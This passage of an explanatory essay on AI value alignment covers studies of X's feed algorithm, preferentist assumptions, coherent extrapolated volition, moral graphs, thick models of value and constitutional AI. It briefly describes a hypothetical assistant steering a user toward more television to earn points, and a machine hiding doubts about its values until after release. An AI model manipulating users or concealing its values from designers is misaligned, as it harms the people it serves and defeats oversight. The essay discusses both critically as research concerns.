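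The audit shows that two kinds of evidence about the same people conflict, and we need a normative assumption to decide which to trust. Many users may really have wanted calmer politics, in which case the algorithm exploited a weakness. But a user may have said that she didn't want an angry tweet because she would like to be the kind of person who doesn't, and Helen may be doing something similar at breakfast.

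Milli and colleagues also looked at what would happen if the algorithm followed users' answers. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, they selected the ten she most wanted to see. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets by her political opponents and less hostility towards her own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

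Asking people what they want may not be enough to find their standards. A user might think that a fair-minded person listens to her opponents, yet say no whenever she is asked if she wants to see one of their tweets. Her answers reflect her actual preferences about tweets, which may fall short of her standards just as her clicks do. Milli and colleagues found that breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of the problem, but the preference for less hostility was then the researchers' rather than the users'.

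The study covered only one moment, so it can't show how users or authors would respond over time to a different ranking. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the algorithm had picked about half of them. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied people's values instead of their opinions about single tweets. In September and October 2024 they asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 values from a later version of Schwartz's theory. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, and compared each person's ranking of the values with those in the posts she saw. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's values correlated at 0.30 with those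 in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a second study it disappeared for Republicans.

But some of the behaviour that the algorithm learned from matched people's values better than the rest. Posts that people liked or reposted tended to express values they shared. The posts they replied to matched their values much less well, and those that Democrats replied to went slightly against their values. Only 6.8 per cent of the engagements were replies, but X's algorithm gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts to argue with them, and that the algorithm then shows them more posts like those. They haven't tested this by experiment, and the labelled engagements came from only 149 people.

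If they are right, X could learn more about people's values from the same behaviour by giving replies less weight. Its engineers would then be assuming that someone who argues with a post doesn't want to see more posts like it. That is probably true of most people, though some may enjoy the argument.

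## Teaching machines standards instead of preferences

If X's engineers gave replies less weight, they would still be using people's behaviour to find out what people want. Some researchers think machines should follow standards of worth instead, and that designers should say openly where those standards come from. They have proposed several sources: what people would want if they were wiser, the norms of a job, the values people describe when questioned carefully, and written principles.

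Suppose Helen has an assistant on her phone that can play programmes and remind her of her plans. At ten one night she tells it to play the next episode, though on Saturday morning she told it that she wanted to finish her novel. An assistant that follows her actual preference at that moment will play the episode, while one that follows some standard might remind her about the novel first. The designers of the second assistant would have to explain why it should.

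### What people would want together

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful machine should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would work out what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and would act on these wishes only where they converged. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) quote his definition in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*

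Railton imagined an ideal adviser by improving one person at a time. Yudkowsky also imagines the improved people influencing one another, and has the machine look for agreement among them. If Helen and the snob had grown up on the same street and argued for years, he might have lost his contempt for cheap clothes, or she might have come to share it. If they still disagreed about coats, the machine would do nothing about coats.

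This is a sensible precaution, because the machine wouldn't impose one improved person's opinions on another. But people who grow up together often agree just because they have influenced each other, as members of a cult do. Yudkowsky also defines an improvement by people's own wishes, so his definition has the same problem as letting Helen choose her own conditions.

Klingefjord and colleagues object that nobody could check the machine's conclusions. Suppose it concluded that humanity, if wiser, would want every novel destroyed. If people refused because they see nothing wrong with novels, they would be using their present standards to overrule the improved ones. If they agreed, they could not tell whether they were acting on an insight or a programming error. A defender could require the machine to give its reasons. That would help a good deal, but then the reasons themselves would persuade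 people, and it would matter less what their improved selves would want.

### Four assumptions about preferences

Engineers can't yet consult improved people, so in practice they usually train machines on the preferences of actual ones. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this approach preferentist and divide it into four theses:

1. People act, at least roughly, so as to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a single numerical scale can represent those preferences.
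2. Being rational means maximising expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and designers should hold machines to this standard.
3. A machine that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
4. A machine that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Against the first thesis, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the standards against each other if she can, and then decides. Suppose Helen scores reading 8 for learning and 3 for rest, and television 2 for learning and 7 for rest. If learning and rest count equally, reading wins by 11 to 9. If she is tired and rest counts double, television wins by 16 to 14. A machine given only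 her choice of television would have little basis for suggesting what to do when she was rested, but one given the separate scores could work it out.

Sometimes a person can't weigh the standards against each other at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. A single numerical scale can't represent this, because one option must score higher or the two must tie.

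Defenders of the second thesis reply that gaps in a person's ranking leave her open to a money pump. If Helen has no preference between a novel and a box set, she might swap the novel for the box set, then the box set for a worn copy of the same novel. But she can avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a rational agent, human or machine, can have an incomplete ranking. They also point out that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are worth having.

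The third thesis is harder to defend when preferences change. Suppose a machine earns ten points whenever it plays an episode that Helen has asked for, and six whenever it helps her with her Italian. If it adds up its points over the year, it will score higher by persuading her to ask for more television. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building a machine that ranks the ways of doing each task but doesn't rank the tasks against each other. Such a machine would have no reason to steer her towards television, though they say it is unclear how engineers could build it on a large scale.

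As for the fourth thesis, designers may be combining answers to the wrong question. Most users might say they would enjoy a program that wrote out copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers measures their enjoyment but not whether the program would be fair to the writers. Likewise, if most of the people labeling insults don't notice a certain kind, a machine trained on the majority's labels will let it through.

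### The norms of a job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each machine should follow the standards appropriate to its role. They think companies already do something like this without describing it that way. When a company pays people to compare a chatbot's answers, it usually asks which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would like to receive. Someone who laughs at a cruel joke can still mark it as harmful. Her verdict is evidence about a standard and may go against her own preference.

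For a general assistant, the relevant standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. This assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, and when her options are hard to compare, it informs her without pretending to know which is best. It refuses to harm other people for her. Her values can take priority over what she asks for at the moment, so it could mention Helen's novel before playing the episode.

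The people whom the machine affects would negotiate these norms. But they may just contribute more de facto judgements, agreeing to a norm because they are tired or because they will be worse off if the talks fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow designers to use norms that people *would* agree to, and suggest that a fair norm is one that nobody could reasonably reject. Deciding what is reasonable, however, requires a standard that the agreement didn't create.

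They can reply that for many purposes agreement is enough. Drivers have to agree on a side of the road, and there is no further question about which side is more worthwhile. Helen and her flatmate could agree that the assistant won't read out messages at dinner, even if they disagree about the value of conversation. Much of what assistants do is probably like this, and a merit of the proposal is that it lets people settle such matters without deciding what makes anything worthwhile.

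Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want a good assistant to let a person's values grow in acceptable ways without manipulating her. Agreement seems less likely to be enough for this. If Helen's grandmother had had an assistant at thirty, she could still have lost interest in universities without anyone manipulating her. To decide whether to encourage or question her new attitude, the assistant would have needed some view about whether she was losing anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes of value from illegitimate ones.

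### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues start from Taylor's account of strong evaluation. They define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend needs one that is open, but she may also look for one quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion expresses a value, because it reflects something she cherishes.

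They tested a method of collecting such values on 500 Americans, a sample representative in age, sex and political affiliation. The method has five steps:

1. Each participant picks a question that someone might put to a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and one from somebody asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.
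2. A program running on the language model GPT-4 asks the participant what a good answer should take into account. If she replies with a slogan, it may ask what good thing the slogan protects, or ask about a time when she acted on the value herself.
3. The program leaves out whatever matters to her only as a means and writes the rest on a "values card", which she can edit.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from the value on one card to the value on another. Participants read three of these and say whether the person became wiser.
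5. If most of those who judge a move say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation.

The result is a *moral graph*. Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, for instance because the first makes clear what was important about the second. Helen made such a move when she stopped calling television a waste of time and said instead that it never asked anything of her.

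The median participant took fifteen minutes. After the researchers merged duplicates, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of arrows. They ranked the values using PageRank, a method first developed for web pages. Suppose one arrow runs from "help her relax" to "help her keep to her plans", and another from there to "help her do what she'll be glad of tomorrow". The last two values have one incoming arrow each, so a simple count would rank them equally. But if each value starts with one point and passes 85 per cent of its score along its arrow, "relax" has 1 point, "plans" has 1.85, and "glad of tomorrow" has 1 + 0.85 × 1.85, or about 2.57.

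Someone who voted for "plans" over "relax" has helped "glad of tomorrow" to win, though she may never have considered that value and might have thought it preachy. Klingefjord and colleagues assume that she would accept the step from "plans" to "glad of tomorrow". They found some support for this assumption when they showed participants where their own values had ended up, next to one value that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 per cent of those asked thought the position was fair. But they say the assumption needs more research.

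The researchers also wanted to know whether the method finds the values of people who know most about a situation. In 60 of the interviews, participants said they had had or considered an abortion, and the value they most often described was "informed autonomy". As the researchers included verdicts from more participants, this value rose to the top of the PageRank list, while its position by direct votes fell slightly. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because it concerns one value that appeared in only 22 per cent of those interviews, so most of the people the researchers counted as experts had described a different value.

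### Verdicts about wisdom

A moral graph records more than preferences. Participants can judge someone else's value to be wiser than their own, and when they do, they are judging worth. But the arrows still record only what people actually judge. In a town full of duellists, most people might say that a man who stopped trying to keep the peace and began to defend his honour had become wiser, and PageRank would then rank honour highest.

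Klingefjord and colleagues can answer that people can learn without a final foundation for ethics. Following Taylor, they think a person can justify each step by showing what was wrong with the value she left behind. But Taylor's account of articulation needed checks that don't change to suit the words. Helen could check her explanation against how she felt about her evenings in the garden, but participants judged invented people in stories that GPT-4 had written to make each move look like a gain in wisdom.

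The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by giving half the participants a story in which someone moves in the opposite direction. If most of them called that person wiser too, the arrows would mainly reflect how well GPT-4 tells stories. The experiments on choice blindness make it a serious possibility that the stories are swaying people.

For the same reason, we shouldn't make too much of the finding that 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, because they might have felt that way about a card that partly created the value it described.

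The interviews may also leave out some of what people think. Klingefjord and colleagues report that even a participant who began with "Abortion is murder" could arrive at a values card. The advice on one card, which they associate with conservative policies, is to help the girl find people with more life experience. A liberal participant can easily accept that card. But someone who thinks that abortion is murder believes it would be wrong whatever anyone wanted. That belief is a strong evaluation, and the card omits it. Klingefjord and colleagues could reply that they were asking how a chatbot should answer a frightened girl, not whether abortion is wrong. That is a good reply, but then the graph shows agreement about how to give advice, and the moral disagreement may be as deep as before.

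### A grammar for values

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to companies and governments as well as machines. It describes how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes "engagement" in a recommendation program, then daily users in the company's accounts, and then quarterly revenue in the market. The person may end up scrolling alone even if the program does exactly what the company wants.

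Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which impose some structure on what can count as a value. The name comes from the distinction between thin concepts such as "better", which only rank things, and thick ones such as "spiteful", which also describe them. A thick model would record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, not just that she ranks it above tact. They describe four requirements such a model might include. The table applies them to the duellist.

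| Requirement | What it is meant to exclude | The duellist's honour |
|---|---|---|
| It is part of living well, not only a means | Acquiring wealth | Passes, if he is the judge |
| It comes from real moral situations or practices | Passing trends | Passes where people duel |
| It is beneficial from many standpoints | Local or situational preferences | Probably fails |
| It improves on an earlier value | Drift and outside pressure | Depends on who judges |

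Edelman and colleagues compare these requirements to a grammar, which limits how people can put words together but not what they say. But people can use good grammar to say terrible things. If the requirements are only a grammar, the duellist and the snob can both state their ideals in it. If they exclude the duellist because duels leave widows, they rest on a view about what is good for people. That view may well be correct, but it means the model does prescribe, to some extent, what people should value.

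The same difficulty affects one of their best examples. They say that if we represent values as bare preferences, the shift from accepting slavery to rejecting it looks arbitrary, like a change of fashion. A model that includes reasons could show that people came to recognise that everyone has dignity. This would be an improvement, since we can't assess a change without knowing the reasons for it. But slaveholders gave reasons too, and the model would also have to include a way to tell that theirs were bad.

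Edelman and colleagues suggest several uses for thick models. For example, an intermediary could negotiate with technology companies on behalf of thousands of customers, and pay each company according to how much it had improved the customers' lives by their own standards. Helen's video service might then earn more when she finished a novel. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. When Klingefjord and colleagues published their study, they had not yet trained a model on a moral graph, so they couldn't say whether people would like using one.

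### Writing the principles down

Companies can also write down how they want a machine to behave. In *constitutional AI*, developers give a language model a short list of principles, have the model use them to compare possible answers, and train on those comparisons. Edelman and colleagues group this method with OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, under the broad label "values-as-text".

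They object that principles written in plain text don't determine what the machine will do. Suppose the principle is "be helpful to users" and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The machine could give her the answers to help her pass, refuse so that she learns more, or explain the ideas and leave the answers to her. Principles gathered from the public aren't necessarily clearer. In one such exercise, people supported the statement "The AI should be fun".

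This complaint is fair for one-line principles, but not for writing in general. An author can say which principles take priority over others, explain what each is for and work through difficult cases. Edelman and colleagues accept that law does this. Values cards are also made of words that a machine has to interpret.

Writing a principle down doesn't make it right. A company might tell its machine to be honest because its managers like honesty, because customers will pay for it, or because the managers believe everyone ought to be honest, whether or not they want to be. The instruction is the same in each case, and the machine may behave the same way, so we can't tell from the principle alone whether the company thinks it is describing an existing standard or inventing one.

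A company that doubted its own principles could tell the machine to do whatever is wise, using what it has learned from human writing. Klingefjord and colleagues think this could work. But nobody would know which values the machine was using, and they might be average or reflect biases in its training data.

### Whose evening is it?

Helen might say that wasting an evening is her own business. An assistant that refuses to play the episode because reading is better treats her like a child, even if it is right about reading. It is much easier to accept one that mentions the novel once and then plays the episode, especially if she set up the reminder herself. But suppose she told it on Saturday to ignore any request to stop the reminders, and at ten o'clock she tells it to stop. It can't obey both instructions, and whichever it follows, its designers have decided which one counts as her own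 choice.

Following preferences also makes a machine easier to hold to account. If the assistant is supposed to do what Helen wants, she can tell it that it has misunderstood her, and she usually has the last word. If it is supposed to follow a standard, the company can answer that the mistake is hers. Klingefjord and colleagues think their method makes a model more accountable, because anyone can trace a value in the graph back to the people who described it, whereas the effect of one comparison among thousands is very hard to trace. They seem right, but being able to inspect a standard doesn't give Helen the power to overrule it.

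There is a good case for letting a user's preferences decide how she spends her evenings, but that case depends on a standard. Suppose most people wanted everyone's assistant to nag, including the assistants of people who hated it. A designer who only added up preferences might have to build the nagging assistant. If the designer refuses because people ought to be free to run their own lives, she is relying on a standard that she thinks would still hold if the majority wanted something else. She may regard that standard as a truth or, like an expressivist, as an attitude she is prepared to defend, but either way she didn't get it by counting what people want.

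Somebody also has to choose the standards, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fear that a single powerful system would mostly reflect the values of its creators. Their proposal doesn't specify who takes part in the negotiations. The moral graph depended on its researchers, who chose the definition of a value, the three questions and the instructions to GPT-4. Preference-based training has the same problem. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that the comparisons usually come from a small number of paid workers, who follow instructions from even fewer employees. This seems like a reason to let more people contest the choices, whichever method a company uses.

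How much weight preferences deserve may also depend on what the machine can do. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, suggest there may be nothing wrong with an assistant that follows its owner's preferences if it can significantly affect only her. But they are more concerned about a system that could shape humanity's whole future, because some people are sadists and humanity's moral record gives little reason to think that a machine carrying out humanity's preferences would avoid catastrophe.

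### If evolution has misled us

Street argues that natural selection would have made our values an unreliable guide to any independent truths. Dale and Saad ask what machines should follow if Street is right. They claim only that designers who take such arguments seriously should be less sure of their own values, not that the arguments succeed.

If realism is true and the argument undermines all our values, every proposal so far has a problem, because each relies on those values. Yudkowsky's machine would start from our present wishes, and thinking faster wouldn't correct them if they were all mistaken. A moral graph would record which mistaken values people found wisest, and negotiators could agree only on norms that appealed to them. Telling the machine to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, wouldn't avoid the problem, because, as Dale and Saad point out, choosing that instruction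 is another value judgement, which the argument would undermine too.

More limited arguments are easier to act on. Some philosophers think that evolution both explains and discredits our tendency to favour our own group or species. If they are right, designers could keep most human values and correct for that tendency. If most participants judged that someone had become wiser when he stopped worrying about pigs, the researchers might have reason to leave out the arrow recording that judgment, though they would be overruling the participants.

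A designer who is only partly convinced still has to decide how to act. Suppose she was 90 per cent sure that only human welfare matters and 10 per cent sure that animal welfare matters too, and an evolutionary argument moves her to 60 and 40. If she follows whichever view she thinks most likely, she will change nothing. If she weights each view by her confidence in it, animals will count four times as much in her decisions as before. The second policy seems better because it takes account of what is at stake if she is wrong, but it requires her to compare the stakes across different moral views. Dale and Saad favour what they call a parliamentary approach.

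This is less of a problem for constructivists. If standards follow from what people value, then evolution helped make those standards, so it can't have led people away from them in general. But Dale and Saad show that constructivists don't avoid the problem completely. Suppose a man believes that wasting food is always wrong, and a constructivist says that his belief is true if it would survive fully informed reflection. If he would give it up after learning how evolution produced it, then evidence about its origin is evidence against it, even though no independent truth is involved.

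A machine that can reason about standards may also come across these arguments by itself. If its designers keep them out of its training, it might change its values when it meets them later. If they train it to give up any value that evolution can explain, it might go too far. For example, it might first reject prejudice against outsiders and later reject people's special concern for friends and family. Dale and Saad add that it might hide its doubts until after its release, as a child in a strict religious home may keep quiet until she leaves. An assistant that only played what Helen asked for would give its designers less to worry about.

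Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a machine much cleverer than people could one day add new values and arrows to a moral graph, and that people could check them. If realism is true and evolution has misled us, people would approve mistakes that appealed to them and reject truths that didn't. If constructivism is true, an arrow that people would still accept after careful reflection is correct for them, and they would mainly need to check that the machine hadn't talked them into it.
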